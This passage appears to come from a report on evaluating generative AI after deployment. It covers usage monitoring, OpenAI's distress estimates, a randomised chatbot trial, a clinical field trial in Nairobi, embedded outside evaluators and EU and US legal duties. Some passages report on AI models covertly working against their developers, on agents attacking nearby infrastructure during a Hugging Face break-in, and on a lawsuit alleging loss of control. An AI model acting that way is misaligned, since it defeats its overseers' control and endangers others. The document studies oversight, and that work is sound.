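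The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the cause is unclear. The people who rate conversations may have changed, and so may the kinds of conversations they rate. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, complaints about those mistakes become rarer and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

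Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they regretted an action. A company that waits for complaints will therefore learn about regretted actions much sooner than about false beliefs, such as a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them.

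### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of severe distress or emotional reliance. It used written definitions of each problem to detect possible cases in conversations. The same post reported clinicians' ratings of its updated model. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than Sharma and colleagues cite for 2025.

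| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figure for messages about suicide uses a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

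OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose the 0.07% is the share of users whom the software flags, and that the software catches half of the real cases. The true share then depends on how often it wrongly flags other users. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000 of them, the true share is about 0.04%, or 320,000 people. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the true share is about 0.12%, or 960,000 people.

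The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Many people will have started a conversation because they were already suicidal, and some may have got help as a result. To learn about causes, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT, or compare users with similar people who didn't use it.

OpenAI's figures also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts users per week, Anthropic counts conversations, and the two companies define the problems differently. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and definitions, so another company could apply the same method to its own data.

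### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A randomised study gives better evidence about causes because users are assigned a version at random instead of choosing one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. An ethics board approved the study, and OpenAI provided access to the conversation data.

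The researchers randomly assigned participants to use the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, once the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. A later revision reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the time people spent on it, so adjusting for time loses much of the benefit of random assignment. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with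 text, so someone who spends six minutes with text is keener than most text users, while someone who spends six minutes with the expressive voice is typical. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, makes the same adjustment, so its more favourable results for voice need the same caution.

The versions could still differ in safety even though the trial found no significant effect. With about 327 people using each mode, the earlier sample-size formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller difference if the analysis adjusts for people's starting levels. An even smaller effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Participants also started with little emotional dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the trial included few of the people a company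 should worry about most.

The clearest result was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the study lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and socialised less, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. In the March version, the regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence, 0.04 for problematic use and −0.05 for socialising. Heavy use may have caused these changes, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot. To separate these explanations, a company could remind a random subset of heavy users to take a break and see whether they do better than the rest.

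Even the overall changes are hard to interpret. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so we can learn little from the study about someone who talks to it for three hours every night.

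A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that daily use shifted people's preferences from talking to humans towards talking to AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The March 2025 paper had found less emotional dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who chose their own. A company that had measured only dependence would have missed the shift, because someone can score low on a dependence questionnaire and still prefer to take the next problem to a chatbot.

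The same paper reports two short experiments in which people shared an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group would choose AI for the next such conversation, against 45.5% of the human group. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred AI beforehand, so the AI group's preference barely changed. Most of the gap arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to one again. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that AI draws people away from each other. A company worried about isolation could take some encouragement from the result, which suggests that even a brief conversation with another person can change what people want.

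### A field trial in Nairobi

Field trials show what happens when people use a product in their routine work. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, carried out one of the largest. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had access to an AI tool and others did not. The tool ran in the background during visits and warned of possible errors, but clinicians still made the decisions.

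Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so their practical value depends on how common errors were without the tool. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About 3.8% of them later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the study might have missed a real benefit. But some of the apparent reduction in errors could reflect better notes rather than better care, because the physicians were judging written records and the tool also prompted clinicians to document visits more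 fully.

The tool's benefits also depended on how Penda introduced it. Clinicians needed active encouragement to use it, and it had to fit the way they already worked. A hospital that bought the same model and simply switched it on might benefit much less. No benchmark could have revealed this, because the model's answers would have been the same in both places.

Staff from OpenAI and Penda took part in the research, and both organisations had reason to hope for a good result. Using independent physicians as raters reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, because the two organisations still designed the study and chose what to measure. A company that wants stronger evidence should have an outside team repeat the trial at clinics that had no part in developing the tool.

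### How problems in use become tests

Findings from real use are most valuable when they change how the next model is tested. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* reports a precedent from medicine, where incident records showing that devices had failed some racial groups led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials before approval.

OpenAI measured emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in ChatGPT conversations and made them standard subjects of its pre-release tests. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor.

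The Astra tests use simulated users, though, so OpenAI would have to repeat something like the four-week trial to find out whether a model that scores better makes real users less lonely.

In Anthropic's work on disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues created 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as telling users whether they are good people. They used the prompts to test a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like and helps to train an assistant. Choosing replies with this model did not much change how common disempowering ones were. A developer could run the same prompts on each new version of its assistant, but the study doesn't report that Anthropic has made this test a condition of release.

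Usage analysis can also improve safety classifiers, the software that detects harmful use. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the output of its classifiers, it found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They also flagged harmless advice about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Developers can use each mistake as a test case for the next version of the classifier.

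### Making monitoring count

A company can collect all this information and still not act on it. To prevent that, it should make several decisions before launch, starting with naming the person responsible for acting on the findings. This person should not also be responsible for user growth, because a finding that people have become dependent on the product may call for a change that makes them use it less.

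The owner needs an alert level, and the company has to choose it by weighing false alarms against slower detection. Suppose clinicians check 500 randomly chosen conversations about distress each week, with users' permission, and normally find five unsafe replies. If the alert is set at 12, chance alone will trigger it about once every three and a half years, but if the true rate of unsafe replies doubles, the alert will take just over three weeks on average to go off. Setting it at 10 would cut that to about two weeks but cause a false alarm about every seven months.

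An alert is only useful if someone can act on it, so the owner should be able to restrict a feature immediately, at least for a few days, and ask for approval afterwards. Restricting a feature is often better than withdrawing it, as with the adjusted vaccine recommendation for young males. For the assistant, this could mean switching off memory in conversations about self-harm while engineers look for the cause. The company also needs to keep the old version ready to use so that it can withdraw the new one.

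People who don't use the product should also be able to complain. A mother who has found her son's conversations, or a volunteer on a crisis line, may see the harm before the user does. The company should give each complaint a reference number and a reply, and tell the owner when several complaints describe the same problem.

Finally, every confirmed incident should lead to a new test, just as the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to test whether models attack nearby infrastructure. The engineers should write several versions of each test and hide some from the team building the model. If they test only the exact conversation that went wrong, the next model may learn to avoid that failure but still fail in similar conversations.

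### Consent, privacy and early launches

Critics object that monitoring turns users into research subjects who never agreed to take part. The objection is weakest for studies like the four-week trial, whose participants volunteered, and strongest for experiments that secretly give some users a version the company suspects is worse. Analysing existing conversations falls somewhere in between. Anthropic says its privacy policy allows it to analyse combined and anonymised data, but few people read a privacy policy closely before asking about personal matters such as their marriage.

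If a company asked permission for every analysis, the users who agreed might be less vulnerable than those who refused, and the company would then underestimate the harm. A reasonable compromise is to let companies measure overall rates without individual consent, provided they tell users plainly that they do this and let them opt out. They should need explicit consent before they randomly assign anyone to a version that could plausibly harm them, contact users about their mental health, or link conversations to medical records. An ethics committee that doesn't report to the product team should decide doubtful cases.

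Privacy will still leave gaps. The published results from Clio and the disempowerment study cover only consumer conversations, so they can't show what happens when a hospital or school builds Claude into its own software. The company shouldn't fill these gaps by quietly collecting more data, but it can ask the hospital to run its own study and share the results, or recruit volunteers who agree to let researchers follow them for a year. Both cost more than analysing stored conversations, which is probably why companies do them less often.

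The most serious objection is that a promise to monitor makes it easier to launch too early. It has some force, because "we'll watch it closely" is easy to say in a launch meeting. A company can make the risk clearer by estimating how many people will be harmed before the alert goes off. Suppose the assistant's 20,000 users in distress each have one conversation a week. If the share of unsafe replies doubles from 1% to 2%, that is 200 extra unsafe conversations a week, or more than 600 before the alert at 12 is likely to sound. The managers should have to approve that number as well as the monitoring plan. If the harm is a death or a cyberattack on a hospital, they shouldn't approve any number, and the company should find the evidence before launch or leave the feature out.

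## What outside evaluators and legal duties add

So far, the company has mostly decided what to test and how much harm to accept. Outsiders can find problems the company missed and publish results it would have withheld, and a law can require the company to allow this. How much they achieve depends on what they can see, who pays them, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

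### Who should evaluate what

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed dividing duties according to who is best placed to evaluate each layer. Model developers lead on capability because they know and control what they have built. Application developers lead on human interaction because they adapt the model to a purpose, change its filters and deal with its users. Governments, civic groups and other third parties lead on systemic impact, which can take years to appear and often requires specialist knowledge of a field such as finance or public health. All of them keep some responsibility for every layer.

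This works best when the organisations are separate. If a small firm builds a homework helper on another company's model, it may discover problems the model developer's tests missed once real pupils use it, and it can complain or change supplier. OpenAI, however, both trains GPT-6 Astra and runs ChatGPT, so it has both duties. Both roles share one launch date and one set of commercial interests, and there is no business customer between the model and the public.

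The other weak point is that governments have the main responsibility for evaluating systemic impact but often can't do it without data from the company. Suppose calls to crisis lines fall by a tenth in a region where many people use the hypothetical assistant. The health ministry can count the calls, but only the company can see how many people in distress wrote to the assistant instead. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that application developers may hold this kind of usage data, so they are also in a key position to study systemic impact.

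### Lending out usage data

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May with Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. The researchers were free to publish inconvenient results, and Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that would help people break its usage rules.

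The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. A company that had tested its model on trivial requests because it expected people to do the important work alone would need to reconsider its tests.

The outside evaluators never saw the conversations themselves. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the evaluators received categories and percentages. A badly worded question can put thousands of conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks to avoid this. The outside evaluators couldn't, because each new set of results needed a privacy review, so they tested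 their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. People in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

Anthropic chose the three groups, found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far to expand it. The pilot shows that a company can share usage data without handing over private chats, but a health ministry with an urgent question still has no right to an answer.

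### Five kinds of outsider

Outside evaluation ranges from paid tests to university studies that the company first hears about when they are published. The table describes typical arrangements, but individual contracts vary.

| Form | Access | Who pays | Right to publish | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testing | What the contract allows, often an unreleased model | The company | Often only with the company's consent | None |
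| Government testing | Unreleased models by agreement, or more under a law | Taxpayers | Limited by confidentiality | Usually none without a law |
| Independent research | The public product, sometimes shared data | Universities and funders | Broad for public products | None |
| Audit | Records, procedures and staff | Usually the company | Often a summary only | Only if a law or customer requires a pass |
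| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, systems and staff | The company or the evaluator's own funders | Subject to redactions | None |

Independent researchers have the most freedom but the worst access, while contracted testers often have better access and less freedom. Outside reports on a model's social impact are on average more detailed than developers' own, but a report on a public product can't show what the company knew before launch.

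The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes an earlier stage, when evaluation was voluntary and outsiders without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. It draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. Interviewees said that results did not always change what companies did or released. The institute wanted national regulators to have new powers of scrutiny, possibly including the power to block a release.

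Even so, the institute thought evaluations were better suited to exploring risks or investigating a particular company than to deciding who gets a licence. One academic who builds evaluations doubted that regulators could agree on clear rules when evaluators disagreed about what they were measuring. Since then, some evaluators have gained much better access, but power over release decisions has changed far less.

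### Public bodies that test with people

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It tests an application at three levels: model testing, red teaming, and field testing, in which people use the application under more realistic conditions.

One of the pilot's scenarios was an application that discusses television series without giving away the plot. A model tester can ask it for a summary of an episode, and a red teamer can try to trick it into revealing the ending. Someone in a field test might chat about a favourite character and learn by accident that she dies. If the results differ across the three levels, the evaluators learn how far the model test predicts what happens to users. This is close to what Liao and Xiao wanted, except that a public body runs all the tests.

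The low stakes of a television spoiler make the scenario safe for a pilot but limit what NIST can infer from it about a medical chatbot. Developers submit their applications voluntarily, and NIST cannot stop them from releasing a product that performs badly. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* describes ARIA as one of several publicly funded efforts still at an early stage.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with Oxford researchers on the human interaction layer. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire about opinions because people had to give up money.

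The study is a preprint, and it can't show how often chatbots manipulate their users, since persuading someone to donate needn't harm them. But it measured an effect on people that OpenAI's deception tests leave out. Experiments like this need volunteers and a working model rather than a company's stored conversations, and governments could fund many more such experiments.

Public money can also support experiments that last longer than a product cycle. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* describes the "Poison Squad", volunteers whom the American government chemist Harvey Wiley recruited in the early 1900s to study the effects of food additives over several years. Ethics committees would not approve that design today. The paper also describes how European car safety rules came to cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as people inside the car. Pedestrians are affected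 by cars they aren't using, and drivers had little reason to pay for their protection.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

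Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

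Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The table also includes terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

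| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
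| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The evaluators can see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff at all. Apollo's team can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

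Suppose an engineer who isn't approved to talk to Apollo wants to report that her team skipped a test before a launch. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it with her properly, which may deter her. If she does talk, Apollo can publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential. This right is valuable because readers who know what the evaluators couldn't check are less likely to mistake a gap in the evaluation for a clean result.

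More time would also help outside evaluators. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute, three people working 40 hours a week would have needed almost ten weeks to read them. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team that stays for four months can check much more of that work by hand.

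An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is funding the work of its first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should not depend on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size could probably survive losing the contract, but the managers who run the joint business would still prefer a favorable report. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

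METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It could still fear losing that access if it wrote something harsh, though its record is fairly encouraging. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence. Anthropic still gave METR its widest access in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions.

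Anthropic has therefore kept much of its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has begun four useful but narrower projects. They examine the models' behaviour and internal workings, and the safeguards around them. This work matters a great deal after the events of 2026, but none of it studies what happens to users, so evaluation of the human interaction layer has not advanced. Transluce's planned second project, in early 2027, may come closest to a sociotechnical evaluator's concerns, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

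### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with part of the Act. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, have the same duties but must show compliance in another way.

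The Code is much more specific about how to run evaluations. They must be rigorous, with internal and external validity and reproducible results. Suitable methods include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant field and have enough time, computing power and access to the model. A company in a hurry could set a low bar for "enough", but it has to describe its evaluations to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree with the company's judgment.

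Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip this if the new model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The first exception is sensible for a small update but risky if the company misjudges the similarity, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 suggests.

The Code's list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation belongs largely to the human interaction layer, so signatories should take evidence like the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues seriously. But the Code focuses on strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that gradually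 becomes someone's only friend.

The list of four systemic risks does not include emotional dependence, ordinary bias, environmental damage or the working conditions of data labellers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a company could decide that mass emotional dependence is one of them. But the company makes the first judgement itself, and deciding that dependence is a systemic risk would create more work and possibly a delay.

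The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let an outsider overrule a company's release decision. They are only a few months old, so companies have had little chance to learn how the Commission will use them.

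A separate part of the Act regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Public bodies and some companies will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. This assessment covers the outer two layers more directly than the Code does. But a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

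### American duties and promises

In the United States, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. Developers must state in these reports how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A product that seriously harmed 10,000 users a year, each separately and over several months, could fall outside this definition because there would be no single incident.

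Two other Californian proposals concern the outside evaluators themselves. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but other laws would decide what auditors examine. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Its list of serious risks included malign persuasion, so a certifier might have had to study users. A developer that could choose its certifier would also have had a reason to choose a lenient one.

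In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The promises don't mention studies of users or society, so a company could keep them by hiring an auditor who never meets a user. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI presents its four embedded projects partly as a way to keep its commitments.

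Ordinary lawsuits can address harms that these measures miss. Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI without having to show that 50 people had died. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general also sued the company in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers can demand internal documents that no embedded evaluator would see. But a lawsuit starts after the harm, takes years, and may end in a settlement that keeps the evidence secret. Lawsuits may also discourage companies from writing down what they don't want a court to read.

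### Can a company evaluate itself?

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" for three reasons. Companies earn money by launching, so they design tests to confirm that a product is ready. Their red teams consist mostly of technically skilled adults, who may not imagine how a child or a person with dementia would understand a reply. And companies test before launch, but dependence and loss of skill develop over months of use.

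A user's age affects how dangerous a reply is. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. A team of adults could rate that reply as a harmless mistake, because an adult would have recognised it as absurd. Williams and Scurrell list five kinds of vulnerability, such as a limited ability to understand what the system is or to stop using it, and identify which are greater at each stage of life. Four of the five are greater in people over 65, more than in any other group, yet most of the protective rules they found apply to children.

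Only the first of their three reasons, the conflict of interest, requires an outsider. A company can hire a specialist in ageing or recruit older testers, and it can keep studying a product after launch. Many companies don't, which is a good argument for requiring them to. Doing both might remove most of the second and third problems without an external evaluator. The conflict of interest would remain, because the company would still decide whether the specialist's objection justified a delay.

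Williams and Scurrell also leave an important test of the case to future work, which is to compare how many failures companies find alone and how many they find with outside help. The incidents they describe show that internal evaluation has missed serious harms, but not how many it has prevented, since harms caught before launch rarely make the news. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, but it was under heavy outside pressure at the time.

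Williams and Scurrell point to aviation, medicine and accounting, which all require independent oversight. Companies in those industries still do much of the testing themselves. Drug manufacturers run most of the trials of their own products, while regulators decide what the trials must show and can refuse approval. American aviation authorities delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Both cases show that an outsider needs the skill to check the company's work and the power to reject it, which are much more useful than repeating every test.

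Developers' best reply is that only they can test a model from the first day of training and see what millions of people do with it. This is mostly true today, though partly because of their own choices. Anthropic has shown that a company can give outsiders access to internal systems and, separately, to summaries of usage data. Outsiders can't easily match developers' speed, however. A developer can rerun a test within an hour of changing the model, whereas the three groups in Anthropic's pilot needed another privacy review just to revise a question.

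A reasonable division would leave development evaluation to the company and give outsiders a much larger part in assurance evaluation. For the hypothetical assistant, the company's own clinicians and engineers would look for bad replies every week. Before a major launch, an outside team would choose some of the final tests, see the failures and publish its conclusions. To study slow harms, a public body could pay for a year-long study with volunteers, and the law could require the company to supply the usage data the volunteers agree to share. The company would probably object, mainly because it would lose some control over the timing.

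### When duties produce paperwork

Rules can also improve a company's paperwork without making its products safer. Williams and Scurrell, who were both members of OpenAI's external red teaming network, cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's warning that audits can decay into rituals. They also admit that companies can capture their evaluators, and recommend rotating evaluators and protecting whistleblowers.

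This is hard to avoid even with their own remedy, which is to measure coverage, the share of risks in their scheme for which someone has assigned a test, a baseline and a level that triggers action. The scheme marks 15 combinations of life stage and vulnerability as raised risks. A company could write a quick scripted test for each, with a language model playing the child or the pensioner, and report 100% coverage. Another company might spend the same money on one careful study of how people over 75 respond to bad financial advice and probably learn more, but it would report only about 7%.

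Regulators can make empty compliance harder by checking companies' work instead of counting it. If a company submits 100 tests and 20 are worthless, an inspector who reruns ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the worthless tests. The inspector should use fresh prompts and speak to some participants from a sample of the human studies. Developers should also have to respond in writing to each serious finding from an outsider.

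Even good checks cost money, and a rule that OpenAI can meet with a few extra staff could occupy half the employees of a ten-person company. Legal duties should therefore depend on how many people a product reaches and how badly it could hurt them. A small firm with a recipe chatbot could publish a page on what it tested and what it didn't, but one that sells a companion chatbot to lonely teenagers should face much closer scrutiny.
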